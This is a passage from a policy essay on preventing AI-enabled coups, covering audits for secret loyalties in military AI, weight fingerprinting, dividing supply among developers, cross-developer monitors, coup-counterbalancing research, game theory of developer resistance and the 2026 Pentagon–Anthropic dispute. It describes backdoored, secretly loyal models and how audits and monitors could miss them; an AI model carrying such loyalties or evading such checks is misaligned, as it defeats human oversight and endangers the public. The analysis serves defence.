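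Rival developers have examined each other's models at least once. In early summer 2025, OpenAI tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4, while Anthropic tested GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini, according to eWeek's *OpenAI and Anthropic Stress-Tested Each Other’s AI*. The companies looked for problems such as flattery of users, self-preservation, help with misuse and the ability to undermine safety tests, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic and OpenAI Evaluate Safety of Each Other’s AI Models*. Neither article mentions a search for secret loyalties.

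Anthropic and OpenAI found no serious misalignment in each other's models, according to Techzine's *Anthropic and OpenAI publish joint alignment tests* (2025). Anthropic found that o3 behaved best of the four OpenAI models it tested and that the other three were more willing to help with misuse, for instance by giving detailed instructions for making drugs. The Claude models were more cautious but often flattered users and sometimes confirmed their delusions. So each company let a competitor publish criticism of its products.

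The access that Anthropic and OpenAI gave each other would have been too limited for a search for secret loyalties. Each company tested the other's models through the interface that outside programmers use, with some safety filters relaxed. Briefly's *Anthropic and OpenAI publish joint alignment tests* reported that Anthropic revoked OpenAI's access shortly afterwards in a dispute over terms of use. The models were also already available to the public. A secret loyalty can pass from internal models into later products, so auditors need to examine internal models well before an army buys those products.

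### Whether rivals would grant enough access

Forethought wants auditors to have comprehensive access to a model's internals and training data, and ideally also to the training code, the code that generated the data, and a full history of changes to both. A competitor with this access could copy much of a developer's research. Anthropic has already withheld evidence from METR's published assessment for fear of helping other developers, and METR does not build competing models. A developer is therefore unlikely to give a direct rival this much access unless a government requires it.

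A licence could require a developer to be audited with a rival's AI while limiting what the rival learns about the developer's methods. An independent auditor could run the rival's model inside the developer's own facilities, with no outside connection, and take away only the findings. *A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties* similarly advises governments to obtain evaluation tools independently of the systems they evaluate. If a developer audited itself with its own AI, that AI might share the secret loyalty the audit was meant to find.

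Forethought also suggests a fallback for companies that refuse to give outsiders full access, in which an internal team would audit with full access and outsiders would have less. This could catch a mid-level employee acting alone, but it is a poor defence against a chief executive, who can choose the internal team and decide what it sees.

Even a good audit covers only the version the auditors examined. An insider could make a small change afterwards, so Forethought suggests taking a digital fingerprint of the model's weights immediately after training and storing it in several safe places. The fingerprint is a short code computed from the weights, and almost any change to them produces a different code. The army could compare codes before installing a system and at intervals afterwards. Every update would need a new audit, and suppliers may update their models often.

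A company that audits a rival's AI has a commercial reason to search hard for faults, but also to exaggerate them. Models sometimes generate false admissions of faults, so a supplier should not lose its contract over an admission alone. The government could ask the auditor for a test that other laboratories can repeat, including cases that are identical except for the names. Even a careful audit could fail if the audited model is much more capable than the auditor's.

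### Balance of production

Since some loyalties will probably go undetected, Forethought proposes a "balance of production" for autonomous military systems, in which the armed forces buy from enough providers that no single one could enable a coup by subverting its own products. Forethought adds that the AI used to design and operate the weapons should also come from several developers. If three arms manufacturers all design their drones with the same developer's AI, they are not independent checks, because an insider at that developer could corrupt all three product lines.

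In May 2026 the Pentagon reached agreements with eight firms, but the government cannot tell from the number of contracts how many independently built models the military depends on. To find out, it would have to trace each product to the AI that wrote its software and the AI that makes its decisions.

Suppose an army has 300 autonomous vehicles, 100 from each of three suppliers, and each supplier has a 10 per cent chance of having a secret loyalty that auditors miss. If the suppliers are independent, there is a 27.1 per cent chance (1 − 0.9³) that at least one is disloyal, a 2.8 per cent chance (3 × 0.1² × 0.9 + 0.1³) that at least two are, and a 0.1 per cent chance (0.1³) that all three are.

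If there is also a 5 per cent chance that all three share a flaw that lets one plotter control the whole fleet, such as vulnerable control software, the chance of losing it all becomes 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.001, or about 5.1 per cent. If instead the three manufacturers all rely on one developer's model, and that model has a 10 per cent chance of being disloyal, the army is no better off than with one supplier. The percentages are invented for illustration.

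| Arrangement | At least a third of the fleet disloyal | At least two thirds | The whole fleet |
|---|---|---|---|
| One supplier | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| Three independent suppliers | 27.1% | 2.8% | 0.1% |
| Three suppliers with a possible shared flaw | 30.7% | 7.7% | 5.1% |
| Three manufacturers using one developer's AI | 10% | 10% | 10% |

If a plotter needs two thirds of the fleet, three independent suppliers reduce the risk from 10 to 2.8 per cent. The risk is probably lower still, because two disloyal suppliers may serve different people. But if a third of the fleet is enough, the risk nearly triples, because an insider at any of the three companies could attempt a coup. Davidson estimates that a tenth of an army's AI systems could suffice if the rest stayed neutral, which makes the second case more worrying. Dividing supply therefore helps only if the other systems will act to stop the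 disloyal ones. An army could prepare for this by giving the loyal systems standing orders to defend the legislature and the courts, and commanders with lawful authority to use them.

Each kind of work also has to be divided among suppliers. If one supplier made all the drones, a second ran all the communications and a third handled all the logistics, a single disloyal supplier could paralyse the army. Each location needs more than one supplier too, since a plotter who controlled every vehicle in the capital might not need those elsewhere. The advantage of having several suppliers disappears if most personnel choose the same product, as in Forethought's scenario about military advice.

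Shared flaws are hard to rule out. Forethought points out that if an army develops weapons in a hurry, the AI designing them may reuse the same techniques and software in most of them. A few vulnerabilities would then be enough to take over most of the weapons. Even developers with separate models can share weaknesses, for example if they train on the same public data or copy the same published method. Sharing methods keeps rivals close in capability but also makes their systems less independent. Auditors could look for shared weaknesses by testing whether an attack that works on one supplier's system also works on all the others.

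AI systems from different developers could also monitor each other. If one developer's model directs a group of drones, another's could check its orders and the drones' movements and alert human officers to anything unlawful. *A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties* predicts that robust monitoring would confine a disloyal model to subtle, low-stakes actions. The main reason to use a different developer's monitor is that an insider who controls one developer's training could corrupt both its models and its monitors.

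Forethought proposes giving autonomous weapons an off-switch that people control and that works regardless of the AI's judgement. The switch would help most where dividing supply among developers protects least, because officers could use it to stop a disloyal third of the fleet even if the other two thirds did nothing. Whoever holds the switch could also disable loyal systems, so several people in different institutions would need to share control of it.

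### What counterbalancing did to coups

Rulers have long divided armed force for similar reasons. They counterbalance the army by keeping other forces, such as presidential guards, militarised police or militias, outside its command, so that no one force can seize power unopposed. The political scientist Erica De Bruin (2018) found in *Preventing Coups d'état* that coup attempts were less likely to succeed against rulers who counterbalanced, but that these rulers did not face fewer attempts. The odds of an attempt rose in the year after a ruler created a new force.

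The later book, *How to Prevent Coups d'État*, uses records of security forces in 110 countries over fifty years. De Bruin compiled them from more than 2,200 documents, memoirs, news stories and other sources (De Bruin 2021, *6+1 Questions*). They cover who supervised each force and how it was staffed, equipped and deployed, so she could judge which forces were able to oppose the army. She combined statistical analysis with case studies that included failures, because studying only rulers who survived could make almost any precaution seem effective.

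De Bruin wrote in *Trump wants Venezuela's military to remove its president*, an article for the political science site Good Authority, that coup attempts fail at nearly twice the rate against regimes with three or more security forces as against regimes with fewer.

To find out why, De Bruin examined sixteen coup attempts, twelve of which failed. One possible explanation was that plotters struggle to coordinate across separate forces because the commanders rarely meet. Another was that members of a counterweight have reason to fight a coup, because a successful junta would probably put their force under the army or abolish it. The cases supported the second explanation much more strongly, according to The Strategy Bridge's *#Reviewing How to Prevent Coups d'État*. This fits the example of the three suppliers, where the outcome depends on whether the loyal two thirds resist.

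Creating a new force can provoke coup attempts, which De Bruin attributes to officers' resentment of a body that competes with them for money and recruits. This can cancel the force's benefit for a time. Suppose a ruler faces a 5 per cent chance of an attempt each year and 60 per cent of attempts succeed, so the yearly risk of losing power is 3 per cent. A new force that cut the success rate to 20 per cent would lower that risk to 1 per cent. But if creating the force also tripled the chance of an attempt that year, the risk would be back at 3 per cent.

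The statistics do not show whether new forces cause coup attempts. Rulers who already fear a coup may be more likely both to create a force and to face an attempt, and De Bruin acknowledges that she cannot rule this out. The risk also seems to depend on the type of force. Attempts were more likely after rulers created militias or intelligence services, but the risk did not change significantly after they created presidential guards or militarised police. Even so, Kwame Nkrumah lost power in Ghana after creating a presidential guard, while rulers in Sierra Leone and Cuba created paramilitary police and stayed in power.

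Other researchers' findings are mixed. In *If You'll Be My Bodyguard*, Matthews (2025) studied coups from 1950 to 2017 and found that plotters were more likely to succeed if they captured the leader, but less likely to capture a leader who had a presidential guard. A reviewer for the Peace Research Institute Oslo wrote that his own work had left him unimpressed by counterbalancing as a way to prevent coups, and he wanted to see whether De Bruin's results on coup success would hold with other measures.

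Counterbalancing can also make a failed coup bloodier. De Bruin found that an armed counterweight raises the risk that an attempt will grow into a civil war. For example, she compares the Dominican Republic's bloodless coup in 1963 with its 1965 coup, which led to civil war.

### What carries over to companies without troops

If an insider at one AI company seized the state, rival developers could expect to lose their government contracts and perhaps their independence, much as a palace guard that serves as a counterweight to the army can expect a junta to disband it. The rivals would therefore have a reason to resist the coup even if they weren't devoted to the constitution.

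De Bruin explained in Hamilton College's *De Bruin Book Addresses Hot Topic* that a counterweight's independence from the army's chain of command is crucial. Independence also matters for AI suppliers, but separate ownership provides only part of it. Once an army has bought systems from three companies, the same commanders usually control all of those systems.

A palace guard also has weapons and stands close to the places plotters want to capture. A developer that discovers a coup has no troops, but it can warn the public, help the government repair its software or stop providing its service. A supplier could obstruct a coup directly only if it kept some control over the systems it had sold, such as the ability to switch them off remotely. An insider at that supplier could use the same control to help a coup. An army would be safer if suppliers gave up such control on delivery and officers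 under several separate authorities took it over. The companies would then help resist a coup mostly by auditing, monitoring and raising the alarm.

The risk of provoking a coup also applies here, though in a weaker form. An insider whose company supplied almost all of an army's AI might respond to a plan to bring in competitors by acting before they arrived. Unlike an officer, the insider would have no troops, but could use AI systems already in service instead. *Civil-Military Relations in the Aftermath of Coups*, an article published online in November 2025, draws on research that finds timing essential to the success of measures against coups. The obvious time to bring in several AI suppliers is before any one of them provides enough systems to be dangerous.

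Dividing supply among rival developers could also turn a quick coup into a longer fight, as armed counterweights can. Drones from two suppliers might fight each other over a capital. A government may reasonably accept that risk because the prospect of a fight could deter an insider from attempting a coup, but De Bruin found no such deterrence among armies.

De Bruin acknowledges that her evidence concerns traditional military coups, mostly in countries with weaker norms against them than the United States has. It does not cover leaders already in office who seize more power. The rulers in her data used divided forces to protect themselves, and many were dictators.

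### A head of state who commands every system

Splitting supply among several developers does little against a head of state who has lawful command of all the systems. In the example of the 300 vehicles, the head of state controls all of them whether the army has one supplier or three, and doesn't need the vehicles' AI to be secretly loyal. An audit may find nothing wrong, because the systems openly follow orders from the top of the chain of command.

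Divided security forces have occasionally restrained a ruler. During Tunisia's 2010–11 uprising, army officers whom the president had neglected in favour of the police refused to use force against civilians. The police could not hold the country on their own, and the government fell. But the officers refused because they had little stake in the regime's survival and decided for themselves what to do. AI systems from a neglected supplier would have no such grievance and would refuse only if someone had designed them to.

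According to Forethought, today's military AI systems only follow instructions, and human operators are responsible for keeping within the law. Forethought wants fully autonomous systems to refuse illegal orders even when a military leader insists that they are legal. Several developers could help a little, because a carefully worded justification that persuaded one developer's model might not persuade another's. They would help only if each developer trained its model to judge whether orders are legal and the government still bought those models.

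Forethought's more direct remedy is to divide command as well as supply. Lower-ranking officers could each control a small group of weapons, so that a head of state would still need many people to pass on an order. Alternatively, orders to large groups of weapons could require approval from several officials, and a court could veto unlawful ones. These arrangements could work with one supplier or with many. A head of state has reason to oppose them and may be able to argue that they endanger national security, particularly in a crisis. Suppliers could make such limits a condition of sale, but a government that objected could look for another supplier.

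## When rival developers have reason to resist a power grab and when to go along

A developer that refuses to help a plotter may lose government business to a rival that agrees. In 2025 the US government gave Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI military AI awards with a ceiling of $200 million, according to *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026). If one of the four turned down an unlawful request, the other three could offer to do the work. Officials can also cut off a company's other sales, as the export controls on two Anthropic models showed in June 2026. But a developer loses much less by refusing if enough rivals also refuse and the plot fails, so each has to guess what the others will do.

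### Two developers and one plotter

Suppose a plotter needs help from only one of two developers, A and B. The table gives illustrative scores for each company's outcomes, where 10 means carrying on as before.

| | B resists | B accommodates |
|---|---|---|
| A resists | A 9, B 9 | A 2, B 7 |
| A accommodates | A 7, B 2 | A 5, B 5 |

If both developers resist, the plot fails and the confrontation harms each of them slightly. If only developer A resists, the plot succeeds and the new rulers punish A. Developer B gets A's contracts but must operate under an unlawful government. If both go along, they operate under that same government and neither gains from the other's loss.

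A does better by resisting if B resists (9 against 7), and better by accommodating if B accommodates (5 against 2). If A thinks B will resist with probability p, A should resist when

9p + 2(1 − p) > 7p + 5(1 − p)

which holds when p is above 0.6. Two companies that both dislike the plot would therefore help it if each thought the other only 50 per cent likely to refuse. Game theorists call this a stag hunt, after hunters who can catch a stag only together but can each catch a hare alone.

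A plotter can change these scores with punishments and rewards. If a harsher punishment cut the lone resister's score from 2 to −4, A would need to be 82 per cent confident that B would resist, up from 60 per cent. If a reward raised the score for accommodating the plotter alone from 7 to 10, each developer would do better by accommodating whatever the other did. Both would then score 5 instead of the 9 they would get if they both resisted, even if each knew exactly what the other intended.

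### How rulers divide their opponents

Weingast (1997) argues in *The Political Foundations of Democracy and the Rule of the Law* that limits on officials' power, such as citizens' rights, last only when officials find it in their own interest to respect them. This depends on citizens acting together against any official who oversteps. Citizens find this hard because their interests differ, and a ruler can take from one group and share the proceeds with another.

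Cason and Mui (2012), in *Coordinating Resistance through Communication and Repeated Interaction*, tested Weingast's model in a laboratory game that students played for money, with a leader and two other players. When the leader robs a player, the victim loses 6 but the leader gains only 3, because half is destroyed. The leader can rob both players, or rob one and give 1 of the 3 gained to the other. A robbery fails only if both players pay to challenge it.

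If the leader robs both players, they face a stag hunt, in which resistance succeeds only if both join. If the leader robs one and pays the other, a player who cares only about money accepts the payment, and the victim has no reason to spend money on a challenge that would fail. Leaders quickly learned to rob only one player. When they robbed both in the first ten rounds, the two successfully resisted 69 per cent of the time. After that, 95.5 per cent of robberies had a single victim. A government faction could likewise punish one developer and give its contracts to the others.

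Weingast argued that repeated dealings can help, because a player who supports the victim now can expect support later. With these payoffs, this can work in theory if players value the next round at more than a quarter of the present one. But the leader also remembers who resisted. Cason and Mui looked at eight-round games in which the leader kept robbing. In nine of them, only the player the leader had paid challenged the first robbery, and in eight of those the leader then robbed that player.

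Repetition still reduced robbery somewhat. Late in the sessions, leaders robbed someone in 92.5 per cent of rounds when the groups changed every round, and in 67.4 per cent when the same three people stayed together for 50 rounds. Developers may benefit less from repetition than the students did, because a successful coup could end their dealings with one another.

Acemoglu, Robinson and Verdier (2004) used a related model in *Kleptocracy and Divide-and-Rule* to explain how rulers who plunder their countries stay in office. In the model, a ruler's subjects could depose the ruler by cooperating. The ruler threatens to tax heavily anyone who proposes this and to give the money to the people whose agreement the proposer needs. If everyone believes the threat, nobody makes the proposal and the ruler never has to carry the threat out. A government faction could silence AI companies in the same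 way, so the absence of a public quarrel would not prove that the companies were free to refuse.

However, a ruler's promises may be less reliable than they appear. Forethought points out that after an AI-enabled coup, the new ruler could replace even close allies with AI. A developer that helped would have no protection once the ruler had its models. Weingast applied his model to England's Glorious Revolution of 1688. The Tories had supported the crown while it broke the power of their rivals, the Whigs. When James II turned on the Tories too, the two parties combined against him. They could still remove him because he needed people to fight and govern for him. But if a developer changed sides after an AI-enabled coup, its help might no longer matter.

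### What each developer expects the others to do

In *Seizing Power*, Singh studied 471 coup attempts between 1950 and 2000, about half of which failed. He argued that coups are coordination games, in which officers back the side they expect others to back. The two other explanations he considered treat coups as battles, which the stronger or more skilful side should win, or as elections, in which officers should back the side they prefer. Most of the Ghanaian officers he interviewed said their political beliefs had little to do with their choice, according to Orbach (2017), in *The Not-So-Secret Ingredients of Military Coups*.

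On this account, a plotter would try to lower p, each developer's estimate of the chance that the other will resist. Officials could tell each company separately that its rivals had already agreed, and no company could check this if the contracts were secret. Coup leaders use a similar tactic when they tell a room of commanders that everyone present supports the coup.

The same method can defeat a coup. In Moscow in 1991, the plotters had far more force than Boris Yeltsin's supporters, but Yeltsin's side spread the message that the plotters had no backing and that soldiers were deserting them. The plotters came to doubt that their troops would obey and cancelled their attack on the parliament. A developer that announced its refusal early could have a similar effect on its rivals, even if it exaggerated how many others would follow.

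Orbach thinks Singh gives too little weight to belief and authority. In Tokyo in February 1936, the army's leaders seemed divided over a revolt by junior officers until the emperor ordered them to put it down. Officers on both sides regarded him as divine, so his order settled the dispute. In 2016, Turkey's plotters did what Singh's theory recommends when they took over a television station and announced their victory. They lost after the president appeared on air by phone and crowds surrounded their tanks. The Strategy Bridge's *#Reviewing Seizing Power* adds that one of the coups Singh describes collapsed because loyal mid-level officers arrested the plotters.

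These objections matter for AI companies. Some executives may refuse on principle to go along with a power grab, whatever they expect rivals to do. A clear supreme court ruling could do for developers what the emperor's order did for Japanese generals, but only if the court rules in time and the companies accept its authority.

### How many developers a plotter needs

More developers can make a coup easier or harder, depending on how many of them have to cooperate. Suppose each accommodates with probability 0.3, independently of the others. A plotter who faces one developer succeeds 30 per cent of the time. With three developers, the chances are:

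- any one is enough: 1 − 0.7³ = 66 per cent
- two must help: 3 × 0.3² × 0.7 + 0.3³ = 22 per cent
- all three must help: 0.3³ = 3 per cent

With five developers, the chance would rise to 83 per cent if help from any one were enough and fall to 0.2 per cent if all five had to help.

The number of developers a plotter needs depends on the plot. A head of state who wants a strong model to plan strategy and look for gaps in the constitution needs only one. If an army has bought its fleet equally from three developers, a plotter who needs two thirds of the fleet needs two of them to cooperate. The plotter needs all three if any of them could stop the plot by exposing it. A government can therefore make having several developers a better safeguard by raising the number a plotter needs, for instance by splitting military purchases or protecting companies that report unlawful requests. Licensing more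 developers without doing this may only give a plotter more companies to ask for help.

The count should include only developers whose models are good enough to carry out the plot. If one company is far ahead and the plot requires its model, the other two do not affect supply, and the chance is back at 30 per cent. If a three-month-old model would be good enough, a plotter with enough chips could use open weights and would not need any developer's consent.

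The weakest assumption is that developers decide independently, because a war scare or a threat of prosecution would affect every company at once. Suppose each developer goes along with a power grab with probability 0.1 in calm times and 0.5 in a crisis, and the two conditions are equally likely. The average probability is still 0.3, but the results change.

| | One developer | Any one of three | Two of three | All three |
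|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent decisions | 30% | 66% | 22% | 3% |
| Calm or crisis, on average | 30% | 57% | 26% | 6% |
| During the crisis | 50% | 88% | 50% | 13% |
| Three that always decide alike | 30% | 30% | 30% | 30% |

Common pressure lowers the average risk when a plotter needs only one developer, because developers tend to refuse together as well as give in together. It raises the risk when the plotter needs two or three. But a plotter who can choose when to act will wait for a crisis or create one, so the risk figures for a crisis are more relevant than the averages.

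Shared owners could also make developers' decisions more alike. Google owns part of Anthropic, and Microsoft and Nvidia have invested in both Anthropic and OpenAI. A minority shareholder can't usually dictate how a company responds to the government. It has more influence if it also supplies the chips or data centres the company needs, and a faction could pressure several developers through that one supplier. In the extreme case where common owners made every decision, three developers would be no better a safeguard than one.

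### When the plotter runs a rival company

An insider's coup would hurt rival developers, and until it succeeds the insider can offer them little that the government could not match. A rival can also report the plot alone, because the police and courts can act on one company's evidence. The insider therefore needs every rival that discovers the plot to stay silent. If two discover it and each independently has a 30 per cent chance of staying silent, the chance that both do is 9 per cent.

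A rival might still stay quiet if its evidence is weak, because a mistaken accusation could bring a lawsuit and look like an attempt to damage a competitor. It might also hesitate if it learned of the plot from a former employee who broke a confidentiality agreement. Its executives might fear that exposing one company would bring harsh regulation on every developer.

Each rival may also wait for another to speak out first. Suppose a company loses 1 unit by speaking out and 10 units if the coup succeeds, which happens only if every company stays silent. If two rivals know of the plot and choose independently, each is indifferent between speaking out and staying silent when the other has a 10 per cent chance of staying silent. Both then stay silent 1 per cent of the time. If ten companies know, each has more reason to leave the warning to the others, and the chance that all stay silent rises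 to about 8 per cent. A duty to report would reduce this problem, since no company could excuse its silence by pointing to the others.

An executive who learns that a competitor is close to seizing power might try to seize it first. Rivalry between companies therefore restrains an insider only if the rivals prefer a lawful government to their own rule. An insider could also ally with a head of state, and the other developers would then face the much harder choice of whether to resist a government faction.

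### When the plotter holds office

A government faction can reward and punish developers before its power grab succeeds. It can take a contract from a company that refuses to help and give it to one that agrees, open an investigation, or threaten to revoke a licence. The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic in 2026 tested how rivals respond to such pressure. A company that wants to expose the faction may also have nobody to report it to, because the officials who would normally investigate may answer to the faction.

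A faction planning a coup can usually ask developers for a series of smaller things, each with a lawful purpose, instead of asking for help with the coup itself. It might ask for a model with fewer restrictions, faster deployment or less outside monitoring. In one of Forethought's scenarios, a popular president announces plans to use AI throughout the executive branch and demands that the AI put presidential directives first. Officials resign and the press objects, but judges allow the programme. A developer invited to supply that system could honestly believe it was obeying the law. Its rivals might disagree, in which case the developers would not resist at the same point.

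Small requests also make the reward for going along look large compared with the harm. The company that helps gets a new contract this year, while the damage to constitutional limits is spread across the whole country and may come later. This could raise the score for helping alone from 7 to 10 in the payoff table.

Developers have reasons to resist a government faction. A company that obeys an unlawful order may lose foreign customers and employees, and may face prosecution if the plot fails. It also helps a government that could later nationalise it. But these risks depend on other people finding out and on the plot failing, while the faction can reward the company immediately.

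An insider's plot may fail if one rival speaks, but a government faction's may succeed if one rival agrees to help.

### Who inside a developer decides

This section has so far treated each developer as a single decision-maker. In practice, a chief executive and a few colleagues usually answer a government's request, and the board may learn of it later. Requiring more people to take part in the decision doesn't by itself make a company more likely to resist. In a later experiment, Cason and Mui made every player in the game a group, and the groups resisted at the same rate as individuals had. Communication between players still increased resistance.

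Employees can influence whether a developer resists or goes along because the company needs their work. In 2018 thousands of Google employees signed a letter opposing the company's part in Project Maven, which used AI to analyse drone footage for the Pentagon. Google let the contract lapse, but the Pentagon was able to continue the programme with other companies.

Staff may also side with a chief executive against the board that is supposed to restrain the executive. OpenAI's employees did so in 2023, though they were not helping a coup plotter. When the board dismissed Sam Altman, nearly all of them threatened to leave, and he was back within five days.

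*AI Workers, Geopolitics, and Algorithmic Collective Action* (2025) argues that AI workers are becoming geopolitical actors and that their action should complement regulation. The argument is strongest while companies cannot do without these workers. Suppose a secret project needs 100 employees, and each independently has a 5 per cent chance of either stopping it by refusing or telling someone outside. The chance that at least one does so is 99.4 per cent. If AI does most of the work and the project needs only ten people, the chance falls to 40 per cent, and with three people it falls to 14 per cent.

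Real employees don't decide independently, since they talk to one another and an executive can choose the most obedient. That choice matters more when fewer employees are needed, because it is easier to find three loyal people than a hundred. AI has already contributed substantially to the recent speed-up in Anthropic's research, so the protection employees provide may weaken at the leading companies at about the same time. That would make every developer more likely to go along with a power grab, as a crisis affecting all of them would.

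AI systems could take over some of the staff's role in refusing improper orders if developers trained them to do so. Forethought wants AI that does research to refuse to insert secret loyalties or help anyone get around security. In a scenario it describes, engineers ask for ethical limits on the AI that will replace senior colleagues, managers answer that these would harm productivity, and the company trains the AI to follow any legal instruction. The AI then obeys some orders that the engineers would have refused, including ones that could later make a coup possible.

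The engineers have the most influence before they are replaced, while the company still needs them. They could use it to demand a say over what the company's AI must refuse and who may change those rules. They could also ask that people from several teams approve any change to a model's training. This would keep a few employees in a position to object, but only if the chief executive can't appoint all the approvers.

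### Commitments, contract terms and shared alarms

Companies cannot coordinate against a violation unless they agree on what counts as one. Hadfield and Weingast (2014), in *Microfoundations of the Rule of Law*, studied how ordinary people can enforce rules without a central authority, for instance by refusing to deal with an offender. They argue that this requires a shared standard of what deserves punishment, and that the standard must be clear, open, stable and general. A promise to stop service if officials use a model to defy a court order or prevent a scheduled election gives everyone the same signal, whereas a promise to oppose "illegitimate" power grabs would leave each developer to interpret the word under pressure.

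Developers would have to make such commitments early. Weingast (2005), in *The Constitutional Dilemma of Economic Liberty*, observes that constitutions often come out of crises. An AI-enabled coup, however, might leave no opportunity to write better rules afterwards. Anderson (2016), in *A Dissertation on the Strategic Logic of Military Coups*, reports that Singh counts a coup as successful if the old government is out of power for at least a week. A company's board and lawyers could easily take that long to decide what their contract allows.

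A commitment also needs a large enough penalty for breaking it. In the payoff table, a developer that would lose more than 3 points by accommodating should resist even if it expects its rival to give in, because its payoff from accommodating, 5 minus the penalty, is then less than the 2 it would get from resisting. Private customers could impose part of the penalty through contracts that let them leave, with compensation, if the developer breaks its promise. A government faction could forgive fines owed to the state, but would find it harder to cancel thousands of private agreements.

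Developers might hesitate to be the first to sign a pledge not to help with a power grab. A conditional pledge would avoid that problem by taking effect only once all the leading developers had signed, so no company would have to refuse alone. The pledge would still need a penalty, because a large reward could tempt a signatory to break it.

Identical contract terms would reduce what a faction could gain by changing suppliers. If every developer's government contract forbids the same uses, a company that enforces the ban can't lose the work to a rival with looser terms. Forethought wants contracts to include rules against helping with coups, and thinks technical enforcement would prevent either side from removing them without the other's consent. The legislature could write the terms into procurement law so that developers wouldn't each have to negotiate them. But a faction with a majority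 in the legislature could then weaken every contract with one amendment.

Cason and Mui's experiment suggests that, for developers, a rival's promise not to take a contract is more useful than a protest from the company that is losing it. In the experiment, a leader could rob one player and pay another. After seeing the leader's choice, the two players could privately tell each other whether they intended to resist. They resisted together 48 to 70 per cent of the time when both signalled resistance, but at most 4 per cent of the time when the paid player did not. When the same three people stayed together for 50 rounds and the two players could communicate, leaders committed robberies in fewer than 45 per cent of the later rounds.

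The experiment also tested anonymity, in a version where the players' labels changed at random each round so the leader couldn't tell who had resisted before. Joint resistance rose from 8.4 to 24.8 per cent. But the students typically earned the equivalent of about 23 to 45 US dollars a session, and the stakes for a company would be far larger.

Each developer could report unusual government requests to an office that answered to the legislature and the courts. The office would tell the other developers what officials had asked for and how many companies had refused, so a faction could no longer persuade each company that the rest had agreed. Anonymity would protect a company that reported something it had discovered, but it would do little for one that had refused a direct request, because the official who made the request would know which company had refused. The office would also need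 staff cleared to see secret contracts, or officials could hide a request by classifying it.

### How antitrust law treats such agreements

In the United States, a developer can generally refuse on its own to sell to the government. Agreeing with competitors to refuse is legally riskier, because the Sherman Act forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts treat some of these agreements as illegal regardless of their benefits.

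The Supreme Court applied that strict approach in 1990 to lawyers in Washington, DC, who had jointly stopped taking court-appointed cases until the city raised their fees. The lawyers argued that higher pay would improve the defence of poor clients, but the Court condemned the boycott as price-fixing. In 1978 it had also rejected a claim by an engineers' society that its ban on competitive bidding protected public safety. Competitors who agree to limit competition are therefore unlikely to succeed by arguing that their purpose was good.

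Developers could defend an agreement to refuse unlawful orders by citing a 1982 case in which the Supreme Court protected a civil rights boycott of white-owned shops in Mississippi. The boycott's organisers wanted equal treatment and were not trying to raise their own prices. The developers' agreement would be closer to that case if it didn't affect prices or ordinary sales. But they would still be competitors agreeing on terms of sale, and no court has ruled on such an agreement.

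The measures differ in legal risk. Developers can publish similar commitments if each decides independently, and the law generally protects joint lobbying for a procurement statute. Reporting information to a public office is safer than exchanging it directly with rivals, especially if the reports leave out prices and business plans. A private agreement not to take a rival's contract is the riskiest measure, but it would also do the most to reduce a faction's power to reward developers that give in.

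The Justice Department enforces antitrust law and answers to the president, so a government faction could use an agreement among developers as grounds to prosecute them. Congress could prevent this with a narrow exemption for agreements to refuse illegal orders and to warn one another about them. Congress would have to pass it before a confrontation, when a president would have less reason to veto it.

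## What rival developers did when the Pentagon pressed Anthropic

In early 2026 the US Defense Department, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, told Anthropic to drop its last two limits on military use of its AI. Anthropic refused, and the government blacklisted it. OpenAI reached its own agreement with the department the same evening, and Google did so two months later. Although this was a contract dispute with an elected government rather than an attempted coup, it tested whether rivals would stand by a developer that officials were punishing.

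### The demand for "any lawful use"

US intelligence and defence agencies had used Claude since 2024, according to the *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026). Anthropic's terms for the military allowed foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations, but always ruled out mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. Officials did not treat these limits as a security risk at the time. They gave Anthropic a top-secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting and, in July 2025, chose it for one of that year's military AI awards.

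That autumn Anthropic and the Pentagon discussed adding Claude to GenAI.mil, the department's AI platform. The department told Anthropic to remove all its restrictions and accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most but kept two. On 9 January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered officials to put an "any lawful use" clause into every contract for AI services. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, and Emil Michael, the under secretary handling the talks, exchanged drafts by email from December to early March.

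Amodei (2026), in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, explained the two refusals. The government can already buy detailed records of Americans' movements, web browsing and associations without a warrant. AI could combine these records into a full picture of every American's life. A promise to stay within the law would not prevent this, because the purchases are legal. Amodei objected to fully autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without a person, because he considered current AI too unreliable to control them. He accepted that they might one day be critical to national defence.

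### The designation and OpenAI's agreement

Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns understandable, but said that the department had many other vendors who had never raised them and would never hold "any veto power" over it. He gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept. If it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk, a label that lets officials exclude a supplier whose products could expose government systems to sabotage or spying. He might instead use the Defense Production Act to compel Anthropic to supply Claude without the limits. Amodei replied that the threats were contradictory because the first implied that Claude was dangerous and the second that it was essential.

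Elon Musk's company xAI had just agreed to let the Pentagon use its model, Grok, for "all lawful purposes". But Grok was not a full substitute for Claude, according to Axios' *Sam Altman says OpenAI shares Anthropic's red lines in Pentagon fight*. If OpenAI and Google had both refused those terms, the Pentagon would therefore have struggled to replace Claude in its most sensitive work.

For about a day, a joint refusal seemed possible. On the evening of 26 February, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told his staff in a memo that the dispute had become "an issue for the whole industry". He wrote that OpenAI also opposed the use of AI for mass surveillance and autonomous lethal weapons, and that it would see whether it could reach its own agreement for classified work.

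At 3:47 p.m. on 27 February, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. He gave the Pentagon and some other agencies six months to phase it out, and threatened "major civil and criminal consequences" if Anthropic did not help. Hegseth announced the designation at 5:14 p.m. and forbade military contractors from doing any business with Anthropic. Taken literally, that ban would have covered Google, which owns part of Anthropic.

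OpenAI reached its agreement with the Pentagon within hours. The Pentagon made its formal finding against Anthropic on 3 March. Michael still emailed Amodei the next morning to say "we are very close here", but no agreement followed.

### What OpenAI agreed to and who could enforce it

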